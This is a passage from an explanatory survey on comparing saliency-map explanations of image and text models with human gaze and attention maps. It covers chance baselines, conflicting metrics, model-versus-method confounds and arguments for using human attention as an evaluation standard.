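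A human map from another photograph is a stricter chance baseline than a blank map, because it has the blur, scale and centre bias of real gaze data but no connection to the picture being tested. Some scores include such a baseline. Shuffled AUC, for example, takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other photographs, so a map that marks only the centre scores about 0.5. But this also penalises a saliency map for marking the centre when the evidence is there.

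The choice of baseline can greatly change how a score is interpreted. One viewer's AUC-Judd of 0.80 is 71 percent of the way from the blank map's 0.50 to the human limit of 0.92, but only 14 percent of the way from the centre-bias map's 0.78 to the same limit.

A classical model of visual salience is another useful baseline. It marks places that differ from their surroundings in brightness, colour or orientation, and does not depend on the classifier or the task. If its map matches human gaze as well as the classifier's saliency map does, the saliency map's score is weak evidence that the classifier uses the same information as people. Both maps might match human gaze just because edges and bright objects draw the eye.

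The top of the scale is the human ceiling, the level of agreement between people, which can be surprisingly low. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, found an average rank correlation of 0.272 between the gaze maps of two people doing the same task, and 0.248 in a second task. A machine map that correlates at 0.2 with individual people therefore reaches about three quarters of the first ceiling and four fifths of the second. In Bylinskii and colleagues' table, gaze from an unrelated photograph scores a Pearson correlation of 0.20. The same number means much less there, largely because the table compares maps with the pooled gaze of many people, which contains much less noise than the gaze of individuals.

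A map can also score above a ceiling based on pairs of people. Suppose each person's map combines a pattern everyone shares with individual random variation, and two people's maps correlate at ρ. A map of the shared pattern alone would correlate with each person's map at √ρ, because only one of the two maps would contain random variation. For ρ = 0.27 this is about 0.52, so a correlation of 0.2 is under 40 percent of what a perfect map of the shared pattern could reach. The 0.53 in the table, which compares one viewer with the pooled gaze of the others, shows that correlations of this size occur. A model reported to reach 90 percent of the human ceiling may therefore agree with a person almost as well as another person does and still miss much of what people have in common.

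### The model and the method in one number

A low agreement score can come from either an odd model or a poor explanation of a sensible model. Holding the model or the explanation method constant helps to tell these causes apart.

If several methods explain the same model, any differences between their scores must come from the methods. Stefani and colleagues applied three methods to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On chest X-rays, the average Pearson correlation between the network's maps and a radiologist's gaze was 0.15 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for Ablation-CAM and 0.35 for Score-CAM. With Grad-CAM alone, the network would have seemed much less like the radiologist than with Score-CAM. On photographs of birds, Score-CAM instead scored lowest, at 0.69, while the other two scored 0.74.

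This comparison cannot show which method describes the network correctly. Score-CAM might highlight evidence that Grad-CAM missed, or it might produce smoother maps that happen to match a radiologist's wide-ranging gaze. Low scores from all three methods would not prove that the model is odd either, because the methods could share a fault. They all build their maps from the same grids inside the network and differ in how they weight those grids.

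The opposite design applies one method to several models. Differences in score then reflect differences between the models only if the method is equally accurate for all of them, which is doubtful when the models are built differently. *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, by Morrison, Mehra and Perer, combined the two designs. It explained four image classifiers with both Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions of a picture, and compared the maps with the human masks for 100 photographs from Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark. Two classifiers were convolutional networks and two were transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention weights to combine them.

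| Classifier | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|
| Swin (transformer) | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 (convolutional) | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.101 | 0.082 |

*Average IoU with the human masks. Source: Morrison and colleagues.*

Swin is the most human-like of the four models with Grad-CAM and the least with XRAI. Morrison and colleagues averaged over the models and concluded that Grad-CAM agrees with people more than XRAI regardless of the architecture, but their figures for EfficientNet show the reverse. The two convolutional networks score higher than CaiT with both methods. This is better evidence of a difference between the models, although both methods rely on gradients and could misrepresent CaiT in similar ways.

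Such reversals also occur without human data. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the heatmaps for chest X-rays changed when they trained a network further. With LayerCAM, the network InceptionV3 had more stable maps than DenseNet201 (an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70), but with Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were more stable (0.69 against 0.64). All the networks classified the X-rays about equally well.

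To find the source of low agreement, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, ran the deletion and insertion tests on human attention maps as if the maps were explanations of the model. For two models that detect vehicles in driving scenes, the human maps did better on insertion in most cases than maps from existing explanation methods, although the people did not know how the models worked. The researchers conclude that these detectors probably use evidence much like people's and that the explanation methods describe it badly. For image classifiers, the human maps did worse than the Grad-CAM maps, which suggests that those models did use different evidence from people.

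Insertion tends to favour spread-out maps, so part of the human maps' advantage may come from their shape. Human maps are smooth and cover whole objects, while the methods produced scattered fragments for one of the detectors. Restoring a car in one piece may help a detector more than restoring the same number of scattered pixels, even if those pixels are the ones it relies on most.

### Do different scores rank explanations alike?

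Recent results suggest that scores often agree on large differences between methods and disagree on small ones. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, compared seven explanation methods for a transformer with the gaze of people identifying the style of Mexican buildings. One of their own methods came first by SIM, Pearson correlation, AUC and NSS. Grad-CAM came last by three of the four and second to last by SIM. The middle of the ranking varied more between scores. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all of a network's layers, came fourth by SIM and NSS, fifth by AUC and sixth by Pearson correlation. By SIM, the best two methods were 0.006 apart, while scores for a single method typically varied by 0.05 to 0.08 from picture to picture.

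Christian and colleagues found still closer agreement between scores when they ranked the attention weights of four models. On average, two of their five scores put about 94 percent of the pairs of models in the same order. But those models differed a good deal, which makes them easier to rank. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked programs that predict gaze and found rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between the rankings from five scores, including Pearson correlation, SIM, NSS and AUC. Divergence agreed much less with these because it is extremely sensitive to zeros.

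Two measures of agreement can rank the same models in opposite order. Stefani and colleagues trained two transformers on chest X-rays, one with most of its network frozen and the other with all of it free to change, then explained both with the same method. By Jensen–Shannon similarity, the frozen model's explanations were closer to the radiologist's gaze (0.65 against 0.48), and the researchers suggest that freezing may give more meaningful explanations. But by Pearson correlation, the frozen model's explanations were the worse match, with no positive relation to the gaze (−0.04 against 0.16).

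A third kind of network in the same study had the highest Jensen–Shannon similarity on the X-rays, 0.82, but a correlation of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that its maps mark the right region but with the wrong strengths. The maps could instead be nearly uniform, which would also give high similarity and no correlation if the radiologist looked over most of the X-ray. Scoring a uniform map on the same X-rays would help to decide between the two explanations.

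Tests of faithfulness do not settle such disputes, because their results also conflict. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports that some faithfulness scores rank methods somewhat similarly, but two scores do not correlate with the others. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), one of two models matched annotated regions more closely, but three faithfulness scores gave conflicting results about which model was better. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys of the field, researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret such conflicts.

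Some of the disagreement between scores comes from the form of the maps rather than from what they mark. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converted the output of several gaze predictors into probabilities and used these to derive the best map for each score. The scores then ranked the predictors much more consistently, though not identically. This remedy does not carry over directly to explanation methods, because they do not predict the probability of a fixation. Testers can still give all the maps the same resolution and scale, choose the blur by a fixed rule, and check whether the ranking holds under a different scoring formula.

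## How closely do explanations match human attention?

Saliency maps usually agree with people less than people agree with one another. The gap varies widely, and published correlations range from about zero to above 0.7. Whether a correlation is high depends on the task and on how well a trivial map would have done. One of the earliest large comparisons shows that a trivial map can do well.

### Answering questions about photographs

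In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a written question about it. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave online workers a blurred picture, a question and the correct answer. The workers sharpened as few regions as they could while still letting someone else answer the question. Other people shown the partly sharpened pictures answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 80 percent for people shown the originals, so the workers had sharpened nearly everything people needed to answer.

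The researchers compared these human maps with the attention weights of the Stacked Attention Network and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. They divided each map into a 14 by 14 grid and calculated the rank correlation for 1,374 question-picture pairs.

| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Off-centre human maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |
| General gaze predictor | 0.497 | −0.063 |
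| Fixed map of the picture's centre | 0.458 | – |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (best version) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |

*Average rank correlation. Source: Das and colleagues.*

The best model's maps had a correlation of 0.264 with people's maps, well under half the correlation between two people's maps. The gaze predictor matched people's maps much more closely, although it was not given the question. So did a fixed map of the centre, which uses neither the question nor the picture.

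To remove the effect of centre bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central one. On the remaining maps, the best model overtook the gaze predictor, which the researchers consider promising. But this filter keeps only maps where people attended away from the centre, so it penalises any centre-biased map, while the full set favours such maps. The model's agreement with the human maps is low on both the full and filtered sets.

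These results are now dated. The two models answered only about 60 percent of questions correctly, and the maps showed raw attention weights, not the output of a method such as Grad-CAM. The more accurate model also matched people slightly more closely, and Das and colleagues thought this pattern was worth testing on later models. When other researchers tested many more networks, on image classification, they found that more accurate networks tended to match people less closely.

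### Compact objects and scattered evidence

Agreement between explanations and human attention can vary with the kind of picture, even when the network and the explanation method stay the same. In the scene-classification experiment by Müller and colleagues, all the Grad-CAM maps came from one network, ResNet-152. The maps shared 43 percent of their most heavily weighted area with people for lighthouses and windmills, 26 percent for indoor scenes and 11 percent for landscapes. These figures are averages over spontaneous gaze, deliberate gaze and drawing.

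Each map in this comparison kept 5 percent of the picture, so two randomly placed regions would share about 5 percent of their area on average. Grad-CAM's maps shared 6 percent with the maps people drew for landscape pictures, which is close to chance. Maps from different human tasks shared 45 percent, averaged over all the pictures.

Some of the disagreement came from Grad-CAM marking odd places. It usually marked the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, while people tended to look at the more distinctive top. It missed a lighthouse in the snow, and it marked a car in a picture of a lighthouse in a town. In other pictures the gaze map was less relevant, because people's eyes strayed to boats that Grad-CAM left unmarked.

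Grad-CAM's agreement with human attention seems to depend more on whether the evidence sits in one compact place than on the subject of the picture. Dining rooms and offices are both indoor scenes, but Grad-CAM agreed with people about as well on dining rooms as on single objects, and about as badly on offices as on landscapes. People concentrated on the table in dining rooms but spread their attention around the room in offices.

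This pattern appears only in the most heavily weighted areas. When Müller and colleagues compared whole maps by Pearson correlation, the kind of picture made no reliable difference, but the way they recorded human attention made a large one. Grad-CAM had an average correlation of 0.54 with drawings, 0.28 with spontaneous gaze and 0.29 with deliberate gaze. The kind of picture probably affects whether a network and a person pick out the same main evidence, but it may not affect how similarly they spread their attention over the rest.

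A 2022 chest X-ray benchmark that compared explanations with medical experts' outlines found a similar effect of size and shape. It tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients, on convolutional networks trained to detect ten findings, including enlarged hearts, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to show how well experts agree.

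Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally located the findings best, but its overlap with the reference outlines (intersection over union) was on average 24 percent lower than that of the second group of radiologists. In the pointing game, it did 29 percent worse. The researchers counted only X-rays on which both the network and the reference radiologists had marked the finding, so that classification errors would not lower these scores.

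Lung lesions had the largest gap, with an overlap 76 percent below the radiologists' and a pointing score 66 percent below. The network detected support devices almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but the heatmaps overlapped the outlines by only 0.163. The strongest point of the heatmap fell on the device in about 36 percent of cases. A coarse heatmap cannot trace a thin tube, which explains much of the poor overlap and perhaps some of the misses. Across all findings, overlap was worse when the marked area was small, elongated or irregular.

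On two findings, however, the heatmaps did better than the second group of radiologists. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, the heatmaps' overlap with the reference was more than twice as high as the radiologists'. Radiologists may disagree about where such a diffuse area ends, which would make the human standard easy to beat. The outlines show where a disease is, but a network may need only part of that area to detect it.

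The network's confidence gives a doctor only limited help in judging whether to rely on its heatmap. Across all the findings, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.285 with overlap. That analysis included false alarms, which have no correct area to overlap, so the correlation partly reflects whether the diagnosis was right. When the researchers counted only correct detections and used the pointing game, higher confidence went with more hits for just four of the ten findings.

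### More accurate classifiers can match people less

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested whether more accurate image classifiers match human attention more closely. They compared 84 networks with human attention maps from the ClickMe game. To treat all the networks alike, they explained each with its plain gradient, a map of how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each pixel.

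They calculated the rank correlation between each gradient map and the pooled human map, and divided it by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two halves of the players. On this scale, 100 percent means a network matches people as well as one half of the players matches the other. The closest network, DenseNet121, reached 38 percent. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 percent, reached only 22 percent, the same as BagNet33, which classified 63 percent of the pictures correctly. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than an average ClickMe map did, and that average mostly marks the centre.

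A second experiment makes it unlikely that the whole trend is due to newer networks having less readable gradients. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1 and 100 percent of the important pixels visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. They gave the networks the same pictures and measured how quickly accuracy improved as more pixels appeared. Again, the networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to behave less like people. This test uses no machine saliency map, so the difference must come from the networks' responses. However, pictures with most of their pixels replaced by noise are unusual inputs for a network.

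Fel and colleagues also trained networks to reverse the trend, using a routine called the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification error whenever the network's gradient map differs from the human map. In simplified form, the penalty is λ Σᵢ ‖z(Gᵢ)⁺ − z(Hᵢ)⁺‖, where Gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and human maps at the i-th of several resolutions, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The function z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets below-average values to zero. The penalty therefore concentrates on the areas that matter most to the network or to people.

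With this training, a vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its classification accuracy improved by about 4 percent. The rise in agreement is unsurprising because agreement was part of the training target. The transformer's results on the animal test are more informative, because they also became more like people's even though the penalty did not target them. A model can evidently be accurate and rely on human-like evidence, at least when developers train it for both.

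Without such training, human attention is an awkward standard. A perfectly faithful map of ConvNeXt would probably score lower than an equally faithful map of DenseNet121, because the evidence ConvNeXt uses is less like the evidence people use. Testers could avoid this problem by comparing explanation methods only on ConvNeXt, but the standard would still favour a method that made ConvNeXt look more like a person than it is.

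The lower grade is a useful warning if ConvNeXt's extra accuracy comes from shortcuts in the dataset. But if the network has found real evidence that people overlook, the grade would push developers towards a worse classifier. Fel and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and an agreement score cannot show which is correct. Their 84 networks all date from 2022 or earlier, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes a growing divergence between networks and people and proposes the same remedy.

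### Convolutional, transformer and Mamba networks

Stefani and colleagues extended the comparison to Vision Mamba, a newer design that scans the patches of a picture in sequence and passes information from patch to patch. They compared it with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and used no gaze data in training. The gaze data for the comparison came from 25 novices identifying birds, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people freely viewing faces.

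| Network | Explanation method | Birds | Faces | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Vision transformer | ViTLRP | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, mostly frozen in training | ViTLRP | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba, mostly frozen in training | MambaLRP | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 |

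*Average Pearson correlation with human gaze on test pictures. Source: Stefani and colleagues.*

The fully trained transformer was the most accurate network on all three tasks, but ResNet-50 matched people's gaze better on birds and faces. Vision Mamba classified birds and faces about as accurately as ResNet-50 (84 and 97 percent correct), but its explanation maps had almost no positive relation to gaze. These results add to the evidence that two networks can do a task equally well but differ greatly in how closely their explanations match human attention.

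Each design had its own explanation methods, so it is less clear that the networks themselves differ as much as Stefani and colleagues conclude. They describe Mamba's visual logic as fundamentally different from that of the other designs. But MambaLRP marks scattered points, while gaze maps are smooth, so its correlations could be low even if the points lay in sensible places. A fairer test would explain all three designs with the same method, such as RISE, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

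The high correlations for faces also need careful interpretation, because two maps can correlate at about 0.7 while emphasising different features. ResNet-50's maps emphasise the mouth and cheeks, but people looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes. The correlation may still be high because both the network's maps and the human ones give most of their weight to the face and little to its surroundings. The tasks also differed, since the viewers were looking freely while the network was classifying emotions.

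The low scores on X-rays could partly reflect the habits of the single radiologist. But the maps from ResNet-50 and the transformer also correlated weakly with each other on X-rays, at 0.22, compared with 0.74 on birds and 0.70 on faces. Something about X-rays, or about explaining networks that read them, makes agreement harder whether or not a person is involved.

### Asking a model for a map

Researchers can get a map from a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, by asking for one. Wang and Vallejo did this with GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Claude in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026). Each model listed 20 to 25 points where it predicted people would look in a picture and gave each point a weight. The researchers turned the points into discs and blurred them into a heatmap.

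For comparison, ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at each of 33 pictures of places such as streets, corridors and parks for ten seconds. They expected to choose their favourite and least favourite afterwards, so they were not looking for danger. Gemini Pro's maps had the highest average Pearson correlation with the pooled gaze, 0.57, followed by GPT-4o at 0.52, Gemini Flash at 0.51 and Claude at 0.43. Gemini Pro also scored best on normalized scanpath saliency and AUC-Judd, but worst on Kullback–Leibler divergence, where GPT-4o was best.

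The correlations varied more between pictures than between models. GPT-4o's correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the 33 pictures and tended to be highest when something potentially dangerous occupied one clear place. Müller and colleagues found a similar advantage for compact objects, although their maps came from a completely different procedure.

Part of the match may come from the prompt, which included instructions to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and readable text, and to favour the centre slightly. Wang and Vallejo suggest that GPT-4o may have partly learned people's tendency to look at threats, but a prompt that names hazards cannot test this. Scoring a fixed central map on the same pictures would be a useful control.

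The maps also differ in kind from a Grad-CAM heatmap, which is computed from quantities inside a network to explain a particular output. A list of points that a model writes on request is an output, and in this experiment it answers a question about other people. A model could predict human gaze perfectly and still rely on different regions when it judges whether a street is safe. These scores therefore measure how well the models predict where people look. To study the models' own processing, researchers have to examine something inside them, as Christian and colleagues did when they compared attention weights with gaze, or alter the input and see how the output changes.

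### Gaze and attention in reading

For text, researchers compare the words a model gives weight to with the words readers spend time on. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), 23 people read film plots and answered questions while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Among convolutional networks and LSTMs (which process text word by word and keep a running memory), the models with more human-like attention also performed better. This relation did not hold for XLNet, a transformer, which performed best of all. The link between performance and human-like attention can therefore fail in text models as well as in image classifiers.

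Agreement can also mean several things for text. The comparison behind WPI's *YELP-HAT Dataset*, also from 2020, treats overlap in the chosen words separately from the kinds of words chosen. It also covers how much a word's sentiment depends on context. A sentiment classifier can more easily match the kinds of words people prefer than the exact words they choose. Its attention weights can favour adjectives, adverbs and emotional words, much as readers do, and still fall on different words from those a particular reader considers decisive.

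Part of the match may be unrelated to the task. People tend to spend longer on long or unusual words whatever they are reading for, so a model could resemble them by favouring such words. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) compares the transformer BERT with 12 people who read sentences either to judge their sentiment or to find relations between the things they mention. It measures BERT's attention using attention flow, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. As a baseline for the effect of the words themselves, it also tests E-Z Reader, a model of human reading that predicts how long people look at each word without using information about their task.

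E-Z Reader serves as a baseline for text, much as the central map does for photographs. If E-Z Reader matches human gaze as well as BERT does, BERT's score is little evidence that it picks out what the task requires.

### What changes the score most

For pictures, when the network and explanation method stay the same, the match with human attention varies most with what the pictures show. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the average correlation with gaze is 0.74 for birds and 0.15 for X-rays. The people and their tasks also differed, so the pictures may not account for the whole drop. Müller and colleagues kept the people and tasks the same and still found that the overlap in the main areas was 43 percent for objects and only 11 percent for landscapes.

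The choice of explanation method seems to matter less when the evidence is compact. The three methods for ResNet-50 differ by about 0.05 on birds and by 0.20 on X-rays. Testing only on clear photographs of single objects could therefore make the choice seem unimportant.

Differences between models are harder to measure. Vision Mamba's score on birds is about 0.6 below ResNet-50's, a gap as large as the drop from birds to X-rays, but an unknown part of it comes from the explanation method, MambaLRP. Fel and colleagues used one method throughout, and DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt differed by 16 percentage points, or about 0.1 in ordinary rank correlation. Training a single transformer to match people changed its agreement with them by 44 points, so a network's training objective can matter much more than the choice between these two models.

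The way human attention is recorded can also affect the measured match more than the choice of explanation method does. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, the same Grad-CAM heatmaps had a correlation about 0.25 higher with drawings than with gaze.

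## What are the arguments for using human attention as the standard?

Agreement scores vary with the pictures and with how researchers record attention, so anyone who uses them to rank explanations needs a reason to treat human attention as the standard. Researchers have offered four reasons: explanations are meant for people; gaze data are more objective than opinions and can be reused; people look at the features a competent model should also use; and a mismatch with human attention can reveal a faulty model.

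### Explanations are for people

A saliency map is useful only when someone looks at it. In the supplement to their paper on vision transformers, Ayyar and colleagues conclude from this that plausibility metrics "should take precedence over alternative evaluation criteria". They argue that these metrics assess human interpretability directly and still give some insight into how the model decides. In the main text, they make the weaker claim that plausibility is as important as faithfulness, and they report scores for both.

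Psychology gives the argument some support. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research on how people explain things to one another. He argues that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuition about what a good explanation is, and that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Data from ordinary viewers is at least a check on the experts' intuition. People also rarely want the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes, so a map that accurately marks forty scattered patches may be no use to them.

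But this is an argument for testing explanations on people, which researchers could do without tracking gaze. Miller also finds that people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened instead of another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, apply this to saliency maps and point out that researchers have never agreed on what the maps are for. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" are different questions about the same photograph and may need different maps. A single human attention map can't be the right answer to all of them.

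Putting plausibility ahead of the other criteria matters only when they conflict. On Ayyar and colleagues' photographs of Mexican buildings, the method that agreed best with gaze also came first on every measure of faithfulness. On 1,000 photographs from SALICON, Grad-CAM had a higher Pearson correlation with the human maps than attention rollout did (0.63 against 0.55). But masking each photograph with its saliency map made the model more confident for 61 percent of the photographs with rollout and only 27 percent with Grad-CAM. Choosing by Pearson correlation would therefore select the less faithful method by this test. Two other measures of plausibility, normalized scanpath saliency and AUC-Judd, favour rollout, so putting plausibility first doesn't determine which method to choose. A plausible map also gives insight into the model only if it is faithful, which the lower-ranked criteria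 check.

### Gaze as a measurement

Mohseni and Ragan distinguish between asking people for their opinions of finished explanations and having them mark the evidence before they see any. When people give opinions, seeing an explanation may bias their judgement, and every new method needs new judgements. Rating 20 methods on 160 pictures this way would require people to judge 3,200 heatmaps. Researchers could instead collect one set of human attention maps for the 160 pictures and use it to score all 20 methods and any that come later.

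Evidence suggests that people's opinions of explanations are biased. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), annotators wrote their own explanations and rated explanations from a model that works with named concepts. They tended to prefer the model explanations that resembled their own. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that studies that ignore people's prior beliefs can misidentify the best explanation method.

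People are not good at recognising human attention. *From Scene to Object* (2026) describes a test in which raters judged whether heatmaps of driving scenes came from a real driver. Of the 120 heatmaps, 60 were recorded from people. Raters accepted 88 percent of the maps produced by a gaze-predicting model but only 56 percent of the real ones. This is a reason to record gaze rather than ask people what looks human. It also weakens the argument that explanations are for people, because if real gaze doesn't look especially convincing, a saliency map that matches it closely may not either.

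Gaze and similar measures are fairly repeatable. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (2021), Langlois, Zhao and colleagues compared human maps from six tasks on the same 25 pictures. Three tasks used eye tracking. In the others, people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. When the researchers split each task's data in half, the two halves correlated at 0.63 to 0.92. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. A different task may therefore give a very different map, and repeatability doesn't help in choosing between tasks.

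The cost savings are real but limited. Langlois and colleagues needed over a hundred people per picture, which is why they used only 25 pictures. A benchmark covers only its own pictures, so a hospital that wants to check explanations of its own scans has to collect new data.

Marking the evidence in advance also doesn't remove the bias found in ratings. If people prefer explanations that match what they would have said, scoring explanations against their marks rewards the same match, though more consistently and with little computation. Gaze is less deliberate than marking and probably less affected by this bias, but people still tend to look where they expect to find evidence.

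### People may look where a competent model looks

A person searching a street for cars looks at the features that distinguish cars from their surroundings. A network trained to find cars may learn to use the same features because they help with the same task. If it does, a human attention map also shows roughly which features the network uses, so an explanation's agreement with the map can serve as a proxy for its faithfulness. This is the most ambitious of the four arguments because it would let one score measure both properties.

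Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, from deletion and insertion tests on human attention maps. They used two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, and 144 photographs of 18 kinds of object. One set of human maps came from people naming the object aloud as quickly as possible, and the other from people typing an explanation of the label for someone without prior knowledge, such as a young child. Both sets were less faithful than the maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++.

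Maps from people who explained the object were more faithful than maps from people who named it, although naming is closer to what a classifier does. Liu and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they have enough to name the object, but take in as much relevant detail as they can when they have to explain it. Giving people the model's task may therefore not be the best way to find out what the model uses.

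The results for object detectors were more favourable. The researchers trained two detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 driving scenes. They then tracked the eyes of people searching other scenes for cars, trucks and buses. They used two sets of 160 scenes, one with 49 viewers and the other with 27.

Grad-CAM works badly on object detectors because it averages the gradient over each grid, which discards information about where in the scene the gradient was strong. Liu and colleagues wrote a replacement, FullGrad-CAM, which multiplies each grid cell by its own gradient. For one detected object with score y, the map is ReLU(Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ), where Aₖ is the k-th grid and ⊙ multiplies matching cells. A second version, FullGrad-CAM++, first discards negative gradients. Both matched people's gaze better than the Grad-CAM methods did.

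The human maps mostly beat all these methods on insertion, but results on deletion were mixed. For Yolo-v5s, the human maps finished ahead, but *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that FullGrad-CAM did better in the early steps, so it had found some of the detector's key features. For Faster R-CNN, the FullGrad-CAM methods seemed to beat the human maps. The researchers discount this result because fragmented maps can distort deletion scores. They conclude that their findings justify using human attention maps as benchmarks for explanations of detectors.

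That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A benchmark has to rank explanations, and human maps can be faithful on average even if maps closer to them aren't more faithful. Liu and colleagues checked this picture by picture for the FullGrad-CAM methods, and a heatmap's agreement with gaze barely predicted its faithfulness. Agreement had a correlation of 0.09 with the insertion score for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for Yolo-v5s, which accounts for about 1 and 3 percent of the variation. It did not reliably correlate with the deletion score for either detector (−0.04 and −0.03).

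Comparing whole methods doesn't consistently rescue the argument. These are the averages for Yolo-v5s on the scenes with partly hidden vehicles:

| Method | Pearson correlation with gaze | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| HAG-XAI (trained on gaze) | 0.691 | 0.099 |
| FullGrad-CAM++ | 0.349 | 0.011 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 0.317 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.258 | 0.020 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.242 | 0.025 |

*Higher is better in both columns. Source: Liu and colleagues.*

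Among the four untrained methods, the two closest to gaze have the lowest insertion scores. Choosing a method by its agreement with gaze can therefore lead to the wrong choice, even for a detector that supposedly uses the same evidence as people. This is not evidence of a general reversal, because the scores are all tiny and, for Faster R-CNN, the rankings by closeness to gaze and by insertion score mostly agree.

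The method at the top of the table, human attention-guided XAI (HAG-XAI), comes from the researchers' second study. It has only eight adjustable numbers. Four scale the positive and negative values of the gradients and the grids, and four set the width and strength of two blurs. Training sets these numbers to the values that bring the maps closest to human gaze.

For classifiers, this raised agreement with the explainers' gaze to a correlation above 0.7, but slightly lowered faithfulness on every measure except the insertion score for Xception. If agreement were a good stand-in for faithfulness, improving one should have improved the other.

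For detectors, both improved, except on deletion for Faster R-CNN. The values learned from driving scenes also worked on 5,000 everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. On these, HAG-XAI had an insertion score of 0.133, against 0.109 for the best other method. Its deletion score, calculated so that higher is better, was 0.756, against 0.741. This is the best evidence for the argument, because gaze recorded on one set of pictures improved explanations for another.

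However, the researchers also tested HAG-XAI with parts switched off, and nearly all the improvement on insertion came from the blurring. For Yolo-v5s, blurring alone raised the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081, and the complete method reached 0.084. For Faster R-CNN, blurring alone reached 0.132, slightly more than the complete method's 0.129. Training on gaze set the amount of blur, but a developer could probably find a good amount by trying a few widths, without recording anyone's gaze. This result also makes it more likely that the human maps did well on insertion partly because they are smooth.

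Langlois and colleagues approached the question by masking pictures. They first combined their six human maps into one map of what the tasks had in common and compared it with maps from several networks and explanation methods. They blurred each machine map by the amount that gave the best match. Methods based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51 with the combined map, and the family that includes Grad-CAM averaged 0.27. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from AlexNet, one of the simplest networks they tested.

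They then used the networks' maps to mask all but the marked parts of pictures, and showed the masked pictures to people for a fifth of a second. The viewers chose the words that best described each picture. They did better when the mask came from the network's map of that picture than from its map of another. The benefit was larger with a guided-backpropagation method than with Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. In the reverse experiment, the networks classified pictures masked with human maps. Their answers stayed closer to the original ones when the mask was made from that picture's map, and maps based on ratings of recognisable patches helped more than eye-tracking maps.

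These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because they show that regions important to people contain information networks can use, and vice versa. But a mask made for another picture is a weak comparison, since a box drawn around the object would probably do better than that too. A network that can use a region when little else is visible may also rely on something different when it sees the whole picture. And the top-ranked family of methods includes guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change between "cat" and "dog". If closeness to people showed that a map was faithful, a method with that defect should not have ranked so high.

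### Disagreement can expose a faulty model

The remaining argument uses human attention to check the model. If a classifier of X-rays relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the film, its saliency map should highlight an area that a doctor would not examine, and the low agreement score would alert researchers to the problem. The check works only if the model has not learned from the human attention data, because a network trained to match human attention maps would get a good score whether or not it had a fault elsewhere. The networks that Stefani and colleagues tested had not learned from such data.

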